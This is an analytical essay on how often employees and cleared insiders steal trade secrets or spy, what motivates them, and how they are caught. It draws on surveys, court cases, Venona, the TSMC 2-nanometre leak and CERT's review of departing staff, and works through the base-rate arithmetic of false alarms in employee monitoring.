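Surveys can uncover thefts that firms kept out of court. Lawyers at Baker & McKenzie surveyed 537 companies for a study of trade secrets that the European Commission published in 2013. About one in five said that somebody had stolen or tried to steal their secrets within the European Union in the previous ten years. About 45% of these companies blamed former employees. More blamed competitors, but an employee may well have taken the secret to the competitor.

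One firm in five over ten years is about 2% of firms a year, if each affected firm had a single incident. Multiplying by 45%, the share of incidents involving a former employee, gives 0.9% of firms a year. The rate per person depends on the size of the firm. It would be 90 per million person-years for a firm with 100 technical employees and 9 for one with 1,000.

This range includes the 41 per million from US lawsuits, though the comparison is loose. The survey counts failed attempts and covers industries with few engineers. Companies that have suffered a theft may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. But the survey may miss some thefts, because a manager answering for a large company may not know about an incident that another office settled quietly eight years ago.

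### What departing employees admit

Surveys of former employees can count thefts that employers never detected, and they give by far the highest numbers. For *What's Yours Is Mine* (2013), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 3,317 workers in the United States, Britain, France, Brazil, China and South Korea for the security firm Symantec. Half of those who had left or lost a job in the previous 12 months said they had kept their employer's confidential data, and 40% planned to use it in a new job. In an earlier Ponemon survey for Symantec, in 2009, 59% of 945 Americans who had recently changed or lost jobs admitted keeping company data.

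Symantec sold software that stops data leaving a company, so it benefited from alarming results. A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing which questions to ask and which result to put in the headline, even if the answers are true. Independent surveys that ask the same question are hard to find. Most of the other widely quoted figures also come from firms that sell monitoring or file-transfer products, so repeated findings of half or more are weaker confirmation than they seem.

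The rate depends heavily on what counts as "keeping confidential data". For example, an engineer who has changed jobs might find a three-year-old slide deck from her old employer on her home laptop. If a survey asks whether she still has any of that employer's confidential information, she should answer yes, and the survey may report her as someone who stole data. She should answer no if asked whether she copied files to use in her next job, and her old employer would not mention her if asked about thefts of trade secrets. If insider theft means deliberate taking, she has stolen nothing, although she may be breaking her contract by failing to delete the file.

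The survey also counts someone who kept a chip design the same as someone who kept a list of clients' birthdays. Email addresses and customer contacts are among the things departing employees most often admit keeping, and they may regard a list of contacts as their own. People may also hide the worst cases, since an engineer who took a design to a competitor has more reason to lie, even in an anonymous survey, than one who kept an old presentation.

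Turning the survey into a yearly rate requires knowing how many people leave. If 15% of staff leave each year, which is an assumption, and half of them keep something, the rate is 7.5% of staff a year, or 75,000 per million person-years. The rate for those who plan to use the data is 60,000 per million if the 40% refers to all leavers, or 30,000 if it refers only to those who kept something.

### Why the estimates differ so much

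The table sets the estimates side by side. Its highest rate is about 200,000 times its lowest.

| Numerator | Denominator | Rate per million person-years | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 known spies with clearances, 1990–2015 | 4 million cleared people × 26 years | 0.36 | Cleared Americans who began spying and came to light |
| 50 known spies with clearances, 1980s | 3.8 million cleared people × 10 years | 1.3 | The same, including many failed attempts |
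| 83 people convicted, 1985–2017 | 4 million cleared people × 32 years | 0.65 | Removal of Defense Department material, whether or not passed on |
| 11 defendants a year, 1996–2020 | 10 million technical workers | 1.1 | Charges under the Economic Espionage Act, including some outsiders |
| 410 suits, 2025 | 10 million technical workers | 41 | Federal accusations against employees over technology |
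| 0.9% of firms a year | 100 to 1,000 technical staff per firm | 9 to 90 | Thefts and attempts by former employees that European firms noticed |
| 50% of leavers | 15% of staff leaving each year | 75,000 | Any confidential data kept after leaving, by the person's own account |

Much of the variation in estimates of insider theft comes from counting different acts. Keeping a contact list, which takes no planning and harms almost nobody, is probably more common than selling secrets to a foreign intelligence service, which can lead to decades in prison.

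Surveys also include less harmful cases than court records do. An employee can admit in a survey to keeping a worthless file, but firms and prosecutors will seldom go to court over one.

Detection accounts for the rest, because surveys, unlike court records, include people who were never caught. A made-up example shows that the highest and lowest corporate figures can both be right. Suppose that 75,000 people in a million keep something each year, and that a tenth of them (7,500) deliberately take secrets for a rival. If employers notice and trace 10% of those thefts, they know of 750. If they sue in federal court over 5% of the known thefts, they file about 38 suits, close to the 41 in the table. If prosecutors took up one in 40 of those cases, they would bring about one a year. Other percentages would fit just as well, so the match doesn't confirm the ones used here.

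### From recorded thefts to all thefts

The true rate is the recorded rate divided by the probability that a theft enters the record. For spying, this probability is close to the detection probability, because PERSEREC doesn't require a conviction to record a case. For corporate theft, it is lower than the detection probability, because many firms don't report the thefts they detect. The next table shows the effect of dividing the recorded rates by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. All rates are per million person-years.

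| Recorded rate | If half enter the record | If 10% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared spies since 1990: 0.36 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Economic Espionage Act defendants: 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 | 110 |
| Suits against employees over technology: 41 | 82 | 410 | 4,100 |

The choice of column affects the spy rate far more than any refinement of the denominators. Counting only people with access, instead of everyone eligible, raises the rate by about 40%. Moving from the 50% probability column to the 1% column raises it fiftyfold.

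If only 1% of cleared spies since 1990 had come to light, about 3,700 cleared Americans would have begun spying by 2015, and more than 3,600 of them would have escaped notice. Foreign intelligence services would have had to run them all without a defector or a captured file exposing more than a few, which is possible but hard to believe. The same argument doesn't work for corporate theft, because a rival's engineers seldom change sides and reveal who brought them files.

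### How many spies were never caught

The best way to estimate how often insiders steal would be to use records that the thieves' employers did not create. Intelligence services keep such records on their own agents, and a few have become public.

Venona was a US Army project, begun in 1943, to decode telegrams between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers in America. The government released the decrypts in 1995. In *Venona* (1999), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States with a secret relationship to Soviet intelligence. Investigators had matched 171 of them (49%) to real names, and the rest appear only under cover names. Courts convicted a small minority of the 349, probably fewer than one in ten.

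A historian who relied on convictions would have missed over 90% of these agents, and one who also had the decrypts would have missed about half. PERSEREC's count falls somewhere between the two because it depends on evidence becoming public, which can take decades. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because the government did not want to reveal that it had read the telegrams, and the public did not learn of his role until the 1990s.

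These percentages probably overstate how well investigators of the time detected agents. The FBI identified many of the agents only because it had the decrypts, an advantage it would not normally have. The 349 also exclude anyone the decoded telegrams didn't mention, and the codebreakers read about half of the 1944 messages between New York and Moscow but only a few per cent of those from 1942 and 1945. On the other hand, some people behind unidentified cover names may have been caught for something else, which would make the percentages too low.

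Evidence from the 1940s may also not apply to later decades. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, vetting was lax, and many agents were committed communists who asked for no money. American counterintelligence has improved since, and modern networks record who opened a file. But a spy can now carry a lorry-load of documents on a memory card. Based on Venona, a detection probability between 10% and 50% seems a reasonable estimate for classic espionage, but it may not hold today.

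East German archives could provide a check closer to industrial theft. Nowrasteh describes a study by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who linked records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service to the West German industries it spied on between 1970 and 1989. They found that without this espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. The study didn't measure the share of agents who escaped, but a researcher could estimate it directly by matching the agents in such files to the people West German courts convicted before 1990.

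The calculation would follow a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that counterintelligence caught 100 agents, that an archive opened later names 60, and that 12 people appear on both lists. The archive then suggests that investigators caught 12 of 60, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all agents, the total was about 500. In general,

total ≈ (number caught × number in the archive) ÷ number on both lists

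The method assumes that a spy's chance of being caught is unrelated to the chance of appearing in the archive, which is rarely true. An active agent who met a handler every month would produce more paperwork and run more risk of arrest, while a spy who met nobody and sent one package might appear on neither list. The overlap between the two lists would then be too large and the estimated total too low.

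Spies discovered late provide another clue to how many remain undetected. Cuba recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies. The FBI learned about her from another Cuban spy in 2002, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment only in 2013, as Herbig recounts. Gwendolyn and Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for about 30 years before their arrest in 2009. An analyst could measure how quickly such old cases keep appearing and project how many more will emerge, much as insurers estimate claims not yet filed. But this projection would leave out spies who are never caught.

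No comparable archive exists for engineers who take secrets to rivals, but firms could create the evidence. A company could examine the devices and logs of 500 randomly chosen departing employees. If it found deliberate copying by 20 of them, and its ordinary monitoring had flagged only two of those 20, the detection probability would be about 10%. The examiners would still miss secrets that were photographed, taken on paper or memorised. A firm that ran such an audit would have good reasons not to publish the result.

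### Ranges for three acts

A defensible estimate is that 1.5% to 7.5% of staff take files on departure each year, or 15,000 to 75,000 per million person-years. The upper figure is based on the Symantec survey without adjustment. The lower figure would hold if four out of five people who admitted keeping data had only left old files on a device or kept something trivial, so that one leaver in ten deliberately takes confidential material. Both figures are based on 15% of staff leaving each year, and would be proportionately higher at a firm with faster turnover.

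Taking secrets for a rival's use is much rarer, but the range is wider, at about 100 to 4,000 per million person-years, or between one technical worker in 10,000 and one in 250 each year. The lower figure applies if half of the 41 suits per million are mistaken or tactical and one genuine theft in five leads to a federal suit. The upper figure applies if all the suits are genuine and only 1% of thefts lead to one. The survey rate of 30,000 or more for leavers who planned to use what they kept is too broad for this act because it includes contact lists and templates that no court would call trade secrets. A working estimate is 400, or one in 2,500, based on 10% of thefts leading to a suit, but nobody has measured that share.

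Estimates of spying for a state range from about 0.7 to 13 new spies per million cleared people a year. The lower figure is the rate of detected spies since 1990 divided by a detection probability of 50%, and the upper figure is the 1980s rate divided by 10%. The range covers Americans who had passed a background check, most of whom never handled anything a foreign service would pay much for. A small group with unusually valuable secrets could have a higher rate because foreign services would try harder to recruit its members.

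The political scientist Scott Sagan points out in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that an insider threat can be unlikely on any given day but probable over time. An agency with 10,000 cleared employees accumulates 300,000 person-years in three decades. If employees turn to spying independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so in that time is about 19% at the lowest rate in the range and 98% at the highest.

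## Why insiders steal

Far more employees take files to a rival than spy for a foreign state, and the two groups mostly want different things. The table sorts the individual cases by motive and adds counts from Herbig's study of American spies and CERT's collection of 48 thefts. It separates what a thief admitted or a court found from what an accuser claimed and what judges or researchers inferred.

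| Motive | Admitted or found by a court | Alleged | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bergersen sold Pentagon information | None | Only or main motive of 25 of the 67 spies who began in 1990–2015 |
| Career or venture | Levandowski took a document to benefit himself and Uber | OpenAI enticed Li to take xAI's code (claim dismissed) | Ding copied Google's files for his career; about 28 of CERT's 48 insiders wanted the material for a job, a business or a competitor |
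| Ideology or divided loyalties | Chung meant to benefit China | Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (acquitted, appeal pending) | Chung acted out of loyalty to China; only or main motive of 24 of the 67 spies |
| Coercion | None | None | None |
| Ego or grievance | None | None | Charlton resented his retirement terms; 11 of CERT's 48 insiders showed dissatisfaction |

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording OpenAI's meetings, is not in the table because prosecutors have not charged him with acting on anyone's behalf. If their account is true, his Saudi contacts would be consistent with divided loyalties and his business interests with a career motive.

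Even the entries in the first column are limited evidence of motive, because a court usually has to decide whom a thief meant to benefit, not why. Chung's conviction, for example, required an intent to benefit China. An engineer could have that intent out of loyalty, for pay or under threat, and the only evidence that Chung acted out of loyalty is in his letters.

### Evidence from larger studies

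The British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), since replaced by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), studied motives across a wider range of insiders in its 2013 Insider Data Collection Study. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the centre analysed cases from the UK and overseas to understand how and why they happened.

The best-known result is that employees who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out three-quarters of the acts in the study, according to NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014). Many had worked for the organisation for years before they took advantage of their access. The other quarter didn't necessarily join in order to steal, since investigators may not have known what some of them intended at first. Project Slammer, a government study based on interviews with jailed American spies, led to a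 similar conclusion. As Charney and Irvin describe it, spies usually didn't consider espionage until they already held a position of trust.

The British study is less helpful on what changed these people's minds. NPSA lists money, revenge, notoriety, ideology and fear as examples of motives, and says they often occur together. Disaffection appeared in many cases, but NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* says it ranged from the main reason for the act to a simple lack of commitment to the employer. The study also covered fraud and other misconduct, so its mix of motives may not match that of engineers who take technology.

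In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), the American psychologists Eric Shaw and Harley Stock reviewed CERT's figures, several surveys and cases they had worked on themselves. They concluded that insiders steal intellectual property mainly to gain an advantage in a new job or to start a business. Most of their percentages come from CERT, so their review does not independently confirm CERT's findings.

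Some of Shaw and Stock's interpretation also goes further than their data. They rename CERT's Entitled Independent the "Entitled Disgruntled Thief", although CERT's researchers found that only a third of that group had expressed dissatisfaction. About a quarter of the thieves gave the material to a foreign company or state, and Shaw and Stock take this as a sign that foreign organisations are developing programmes like those used to recruit spies. But the figure doesn't show whether the organisations approached the thieves or the thieves approached them.

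Shaw and Stock also draw on a 2009 survey of departing employees that the Ponemon Institute ran for Symantec, the company that published their review. Of the employees who took data, 67% did so to help get a new job or perform well in it. This supports the career explanation, at least for the minor cases that surveys mostly pick up.

Shaw and Stock report that 61% of survey respondents with a negative attitude to their company took data, compared with 26% of those with a favourable one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 59% of all respondents who took data. If everyone belonged to one of the two groups, about 94% of them must have disliked their employer. Shaw and Stock may have reversed the percentages, and the survey may have found that, of the people who took data, 61% disliked the company and 26% liked it. In that case, the figures don't show how often contented employees take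 data.

### The critical path to theft

Shaw helped develop the critical-path model and later described it with Laura Sellers. The model treats an insider's crime as the end of a process, rather than looking for a type of person who commits it. It has four steps, which NPSA also teaches to British employers. One of Shaw and Stock's cases, involving a man whose employer used proprietary financial processes, shows how the steps are meant to work.

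1. **Predispositions** are present before the person joins. They include serious mental health problems, a sense of entitlement, earlier rule-breaking, and friends or relatives connected with a competitor. The man in this case was prone to angry, impulsive acts and blamed others for his problems.
2. **Stressors** then put the person under pressure. They can be personal, such as debt or divorce, or professional, such as a demotion or a dispute over who owns an invention. This man had spent beyond his means, and his employer gave him a poor review and put him on probation.
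3. **Concerning behaviour** follows, which managers have a chance to notice. Examples are conflicts with colleagues, missed work, and breaches of security or travel rules. The firm discovered irregularities in the man's trading.
4. **A poor organisational response** makes matters worse. The employer may miss the behaviour, fail to investigate it, or punish the person without preparing for the reaction. The firm dismissed the man but left his remote access switched on. He took client information and details of the financial processes to a new job, then destroyed the firm's copies remotely.

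Shaw and Stock depict the path to theft as a funnel in which fewer people reach each step, but those who do are more willing to act. A person can leave the path at any point, for example because treatment helps, a manager resolves a dispute, or the person finds another job.

Shaw and Stock also try to explain why only some of the people who think about stealing go on to do it. In their account, an employee may brood over a theft for a long time and then act after a professional setback or an approach from an outsider. This would explain why some thefts look spontaneous when they are not. But they acknowledge that no controlled research had examined how people who only think about theft differ from those who commit it.

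### How well the path predicts theft

Nobody has counted how many employees match the model and never steal, but they must vastly outnumber the thieves. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, says that a narcissistic and antisocial personality type is the most common in studies of spies, but that its traits relatively rarely lead to malicious acts. NPSA thinks it extremely unlikely that any single indicator will ever reliably identify an insider, and warns that even a cluster of worrying behaviours is likely to have an innocent explanation.

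A model could be right about what leads insiders to steal and still be a poor way to pick out thieves. Suppose a firm has 10,000 technical staff, four of whom take secrets for a rival each year. If 80% of thieves and 10% of honest employees match the model, the firm would flag about three thieves and 1,000 honest people. A flagged employee would be eight times as likely to steal as the average employee, but more than 99% of those flagged would be innocent.

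The evidence also doesn't show whether it is right about the causes. Shaw and Stock wrote in 2011 that no controlled studies had yet compared how often people with and without these characteristics later steal. The British study can't provide that comparison because it reviewed only cases in which somebody had done something wrong. In a fair test, researchers would code the personnel files of thieves and of honest colleagues in similar jobs without knowing who had stolen.

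Without such a test, hindsight can make the model look better than it is. An investigator who already knows that an engineer stole will look for a debt, a divorce or a bad review, but most employees will have had at least one of these over several years. The fourth step, a poor response by the employer, is especially hard to disprove. It includes missing the behaviour, doing too little about it and reacting in a way that raises the risk, and almost any employer that suffers a theft will have made at least one of these mistakes.

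The path also fits aggrieved insiders better than ambitious ones. Ding began copying files while looking for a job in China, and Levandowski made his main download while negotiating with Uber. Both had attractive prospects. Ding's earlier rejections could count as stressors, but most people who apply for several jobs get some rejections. Shaw and Stock themselves say that the planners in CERT's second group may show no discontent before they leave.

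Some of the evidence that grievance motivates insiders comes from other kinds of crime. Shaw and Stock cite a Carnegie Mellon study in which events such as a dismissal or a dispute with the employer triggered 92% of insider cases. They do not present that as a figure for theft of intellectual property. CERT found signs of dissatisfaction in only 23% of those thefts. Court records probably understate dissatisfaction, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many technology thieves are not especially angry.

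### Money as a cover for injured pride

Psychiatrists and psychologists who study spies often distrust the motives spies give. David Charney, a psychiatrist, has interviewed several convicted spies, including the FBI agent Robert Hanssen. Charney and Irvin argue that, of the MICE motives (money, ideology, coercion and ego), all but coercion can be ways of expressing ego. A spy may value a payment as proof of success as well as for what it buys. They also suggest that spies who seem to crave excitement may have low self-esteem after a personal or professional setback, and enjoy feeling superior to the colleagues they deceive.

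The psychologist Ursula Wilder argues in *Why Spy Now?* (2017) that people turn to espionage or leaking because of a combination of a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. The traits she emphasises are psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. The crisis may be visible, such as a looming bankruptcy, or hidden, such as lasting rage over a perceived slight. The person then loses perspective and sees spying as a way out. Of the three, Wilder thinks the internet has changed opportunity most, by making it much easier to find someone who wants the information.

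She accepts that many people, perhaps most, have some of these traits and never do anything wrong. She thinks healthy people also have qualities that balance the traits, such as empathy or an ability to think about consequences. This is plausible, but a psychologist who already knows somebody spied may be quicker to conclude that the balancing qualities were missing.

Interviews with imprisoned spies may give a distorted picture of their motives. Project Slammer began with 30 imprisoned spies who agreed to hours of testing and discussion. People who enjoy talking about themselves may be more willing to take part, which would make spies seem more self-important than they are. Prisoners may also prefer to blame a professional grievance rather than greed. The researchers also interviewed people who had known the spies, which is a useful check, but those people knew by then how the cases had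 turned out, and this may have affected what they remembered.

The claim about ego is also so broad that it is difficult to test. If wanting money and serving a cause both count as expressions of ego, almost no voluntary spy could be a counterexample. A narrower claim, such as that injured pride matters more than money, would be testable. If it were true, large debts should be no more common among spies than among colleagues who stayed honest, but recently losing a promotion should be more common among spies.

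The psychiatric accounts cannot be assumed to fit every insider. Wilder deliberately writes about self-serving spies and leaves out those she calls heroic, so her list of traits may not describe someone like Chung, who seems to have acted for a country. None of these interviews was with an engineer who took files to a competitor. Pride may still play a part in such thefts, since Shaw and Stock list quarrels over pay, promotion and the ownership of inventions among the events that preceded thefts. Such a quarrel can make an employee feel justified in taking files for a new job. There is then little point in asking whether pride or career was the "real" motive, because the employee took the files to advance a career and hurt pride made the theft seem acceptable.

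### How motives differ by type of theft

Most commercial thefts that reach court have career motives. Of CERT's 48 insiders, about 58% stole for career reasons and only 4% sold information. Some who worked with a competitor may have done it for pay, and a better job is itself worth money, so career and financial motives are harder to separate than they appear in these figures.

Money and divided loyalties dominate espionage, although money's clear lead in the 1980s had almost gone among Americans who began spying later.

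A foreign beneficiary is weak evidence of which pattern applies. Ding's files were meant for ventures in China, but his conduct looks more like an engineer's starting a rival company than like Chung's. An investigator who inferred loyalty to China from the files' destination would have misread his motive, and the judge's view of the evidence implies that the prosecutors made this mistake.

Coercion is rare in the known cases. Money or divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 49 of the 67 later spies. The other 18 (27%) had other motives, including grievance, thrills and a wish to please somebody, so coercion can account for only some of them. Charney and Irvin call coercion the least reliable way to recruit a spy. A foreign service that can find a willing volunteer has little reason to use threats.

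The records could still miss some coercion. According to Wilder, unscrupulous intelligence services may increase a target's gambling debts, or create a crisis for a relative, and then offer espionage as the solution. A researcher who saw only the debts and the payments would probably record the motive as money. Someone whose family abroad is under threat may also stay silent after an arrest, because the threat continues.

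There is reason to think that the undercount of coercion is not enormous. A defendant who acted under threat would usually want the judge to know, because it could reduce the sentence, and defence lawyers look for such evidence. Coercion is therefore more likely to be hidden in cases that never reached court, or in those recorded as spying for money, than to explain why most known spies acted.

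## How insiders are caught

Most insiders and accused insiders whose discovery is well documented were discovered through something other than their employer's own checks. The table sorts ten people by what first exposed them. Two of them, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, were engineers at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

| What first exposed the person | Person | Time from first known act to discovery |
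|---|---|---|
| Accident | Levandowski (a supplier's misdirected email) | About 12 months after the main download |
| Accident | A research engineer in CERT's file (a remark in a job interview) | More than 5 years |
| Outsider's tip about a public appearance | Ding | 19 months |
| Another investigation | Chung | About 20 years |
| Another investigation | Velazquez (accused) | 19 years after her alleged recruitment |
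| Foreign source | Hall (decoded Soviet telegrams; never charged) | At most 8 years |
| Employer's search of a room | Alfozan (accused) | 2 days for the device, about 4 weeks for the alleged recordings |
| Employer's monitoring | Li (accused) | 17 days |
| Employer's monitoring, by its own account | Wu and Ko | About 23 months |

None of the ten was discovered through a colleague's report. Ding's case is the hardest to classify because Google's monitoring detected some of his uploads four weeks before a tip exposed the rest.

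The two quickest discoveries came from routine checks by the employer, a log review at xAI and a room search at OpenAI. The two slowest came from counterintelligence work that reached the person through another suspect. Ten people are too few to show which route is most common, and the times to discovery are too short to represent insiders in general because they leave out anyone still undetected.

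### Tips and automated monitoring

Studies of fraud have much larger samples. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposed only about 3%, and surveillance about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

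Frauds detected by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, and those detected by surveillance six, compared with 12 months both for frauds detected through tips and for all frauds. ACFE's 3% share for automated monitoring covers all victim organisations, including those without such software, so it doesn't show that monitoring works badly. Tips also depend on what the employer provides. Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without, although firms that set up hotlines may have better controls in general.

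In both fraud and technology theft, trusted people misuse access they need for their jobs, and most try to hide it. But fraud usually leaves a gap in the accounts, which an auditor can find by comparing two sets of figures. Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so many internal auditing methods have no close equivalent for detecting stolen designs.

Tips about technology are probably rarer too. Customers and suppliers may notice a false invoice or a demand for a bribe because it costs them money, but the outsiders best placed to notice a stolen design work for the company that benefits from it. Even so, surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in Herbig's study of American spies, who, like technology thieves, mostly passed on information rather than money or goods. The 43% figure is therefore a reason to take tips seriously, but it is a poor estimate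 of the share of technology thieves they expose.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre leak

TSMC, the main producer of advanced AI chips, says its own monitoring exposed a leak from its 2-nanometre manufacturing process. The central figure, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said that Chen repeatedly asked Wu and Ko for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. He wanted to help his new employer improve its etching machines and win more orders from TSMC.

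The leak began in August 2023, when Chen met Wu in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and Wu opened a file of trade secrets on his work laptop, according to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*. Monitoring software would have had little to flag, because an engineer opening a work file on a work laptop looks like normal work.

TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, about 23 months later. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*, it said its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" had identified the problem early. It gave no details, citing the legal proceedings.

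The Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, published a more specific account, which TSMC has not confirmed. According to TrendForce's summary, employees repeatedly opened confidential 2-nanometre data for exactly three minutes at a time. This prompted a closer look, which showed that they were logging in from home and photographing the screen with their phones. If the account is right, the pattern of access exposed them. Software that tracked only downloads and uploads would have missed the photography, which involves neither.

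The leak had run for almost two years, so TSMC's claim to have detected it "early" is generous. TSMC may mean that it acted soon after the odd pattern appeared. It also has a commercial reason to praise its security, since its customers trust it with their chip designs.

Prosecutors detained Chen, Wu and Ko in late July and indicted them in August. They later found more TSMC secrets, which the company's monitoring had apparently missed, in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. These concerned chip processes of 14 nanometres and below. Prosecutors charged a third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin, whom they accused of destroying evidence. On this account, the criminal investigation led to the third engineer after TSMC's monitoring had led to the other two.

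On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Lu received a suspended sentence of ten months. The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), in the first case against a company under the National Security Act's rules on "national core key technologies". It suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury.

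The company had admitted the offence and settled with TSMC, and neither it nor the prosecutors appealed its sentence, according to UDN's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*. In July the Supreme Court rejected appeals from the two Chens, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

### Reviewing departing employees

CERT proposed a check on employees who are leaving, because more than half of the technology thieves it studied took at least some material within about a month of leaving. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) describes how the check would work. It would not have covered Wu and Ko, who were still working at TSMC when they leaked its secrets.

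The employer first gets its staff to agree to monitoring and to its ownership of their work. When someone with access to valuable material resigns, or the employer plans to dismiss them, the personnel department tells the IT staff. The IT staff search the person's logs from the last 30 days of employment for large downloads to a laptop or removable drive, emails to competitors or to the person's own account, and uploads to webmail. If they find something suspicious, they tell the people responsible for the data, and the employer can confront the person at the exit interview.

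Moore and colleagues include a sample email search rule that lists departing employees' messages to addresses outside the company when they total more than 50,000 bytes in a day. A single phone photograph is usually larger than that, so the rule would now flag many honest leavers. It also identifies leavers by their disabled accounts, so it would raise an alarm only after they had gone. Moore and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and expect firms to adapt the rule. They knew of no firm that had used the whole procedure.

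#### Testing the window

The 2013 study by Moore and colleagues tested how long the review window should be. They started with 93 thefts of intellectual property in CERT's file but could use only 26. In the others, the events did not happen in the right order or the records lacked exact dates. They then fitted a curve to the time between each insider's last theft and departure. On that curve, the share of last thefts that fall within *n* days of leaving is

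share = 1 − (1 − 0.0205)ⁿ

Simulations from the curve produced the estimate of about 70% for a two-month review, and put slightly more than 30% of last thefts within three weeks of departure. The formula gives about 46% for the 30-day review originally proposed, which would therefore have missed more than half. Reviewing more than about 130 days adds little.

The curve is a rough guide at best, since it differed significantly from the 26 real cases (p = 0.017). Moore and colleagues used it anyway because it fitted better than the alternatives and they thought it erred towards a longer window.

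#### Whom the review misses

All 26 insiders stole before they left, and their employers found out afterwards. The test therefore does not cover people who steal for years while staying in their jobs, as Chung did, or former employees whose logins still work.

The review would have had mixed results for the engineers at AI and self-driving companies. xAI says that Li copied its files a week before his last day, which either a 30-day or a 60-day review would have covered. Levandowski's main download came 47 days before he resigned without notice, so only a 60-day review would have covered it. Neither would have covered Ding's main series of uploads.

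Thieves may also learn about the window and copy files earlier. Moore and colleagues accept this risk but expect, without offering evidence, that the review will deter at least as many people as it makes stealthier. Deterrence is plausible for the many thieves in CERT's file who were opportunists with little technical skill, but less so for an insider with a patient foreign handler.

### Why most alarms are false

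When thieves are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly honest people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom steal secrets in a given year. That is 1,000 per million, within the range estimated earlier for theft on a rival's behalf. If a detector flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of the honest staff over the year, it flags on average 4.5 thieves and about 50 honest people, so only about one in 12 of the people flagged is a thief. The table varies the two rates.

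| Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 250 | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level raises the share of flags that are correct to almost half, while catching every thief barely changes it. A firm choosing between two products should therefore give more weight to how often each one flags honest people than to how many thieves it catches. The firm should also ask what period the false-alarm rate covers, because a detector that flags 1% of 5,000 honest employees every working day would produce 50 false alarms a day.

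The odds that an alarm is correct are much lower for spying. At 13 new spies per million people a year, the top of the estimated range for Americans with security clearances, a firm with 5,000 staff would have one new spy about every 15 years. The same detector would produce around 850 false alarms for each spy it flagged.

Checking only departing staff makes each flag more likely to be right. If 750 people leave in a year and four of the five thieves are among them, the detector flags an average of 3.6 thieves and about 7.5 honest leavers, so about a third of the flags are right. But departing staff often save family photographs, contacts and samples of their work. If the detector flags 10% of the honest leavers instead of 1%, fewer than 5% of the flags are right.

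The 90% and 1% are invented, and the real rates are hard to measure. Researchers who test a detector on a company's real logs need to know who stole, and they will wrongly count any thief the company never caught as honest. They can add made-up thefts to the logs or simulate the logs entirely, but this tests the detector only on the kinds of theft that somebody imagined. Real employees' ordinary work is also likely to be more varied than simulated work, so a detector that scores well on simulated logs may raise far more false alarms in practice.

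Moore and colleagues wanted to test their review inside real organisations, but thought this would be difficult because thefts are infrequent and extra scrutiny could lead to false accusations. TSMC's success doesn't show its error rate either, because the company has not explained how its monitoring works or said how many honest engineers it flagged.

### The costs of monitoring

A false alarm does little harm if an analyst checks a log and closes the case, but it can ruin an engineer's career if the firm suspends them, contacts their new employer or calls the police. In the example, a firm that accused everyone its detector flagged would wrongly accuse 50 people a year and catch four or five thieves.

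Moore and colleagues warn against choosing whom to monitor by ethnicity, gender or creed, and recommend the same criteria for everyone who leaves. A firm might concentrate on staff from particular countries to reduce false alarms, but a rule that never mentions origin can also single them out. Moore and colleagues also suggest narrowing the email search to suspect addresses, for example by country code. Such a rule could flag an engineer who sends photographs to her parents in China and miss a colleague who sends designs to a start-up in California.

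Focusing on staff with foreign ties is the wrong way to look for most thefts, since only about a quarter of those in CERT's detailed sample had a foreign beneficiary. A firm that mainly checks these staff will still mainly find thieves with foreign ties, which would make the focus seem justified. The same bias may affect prosecutions.

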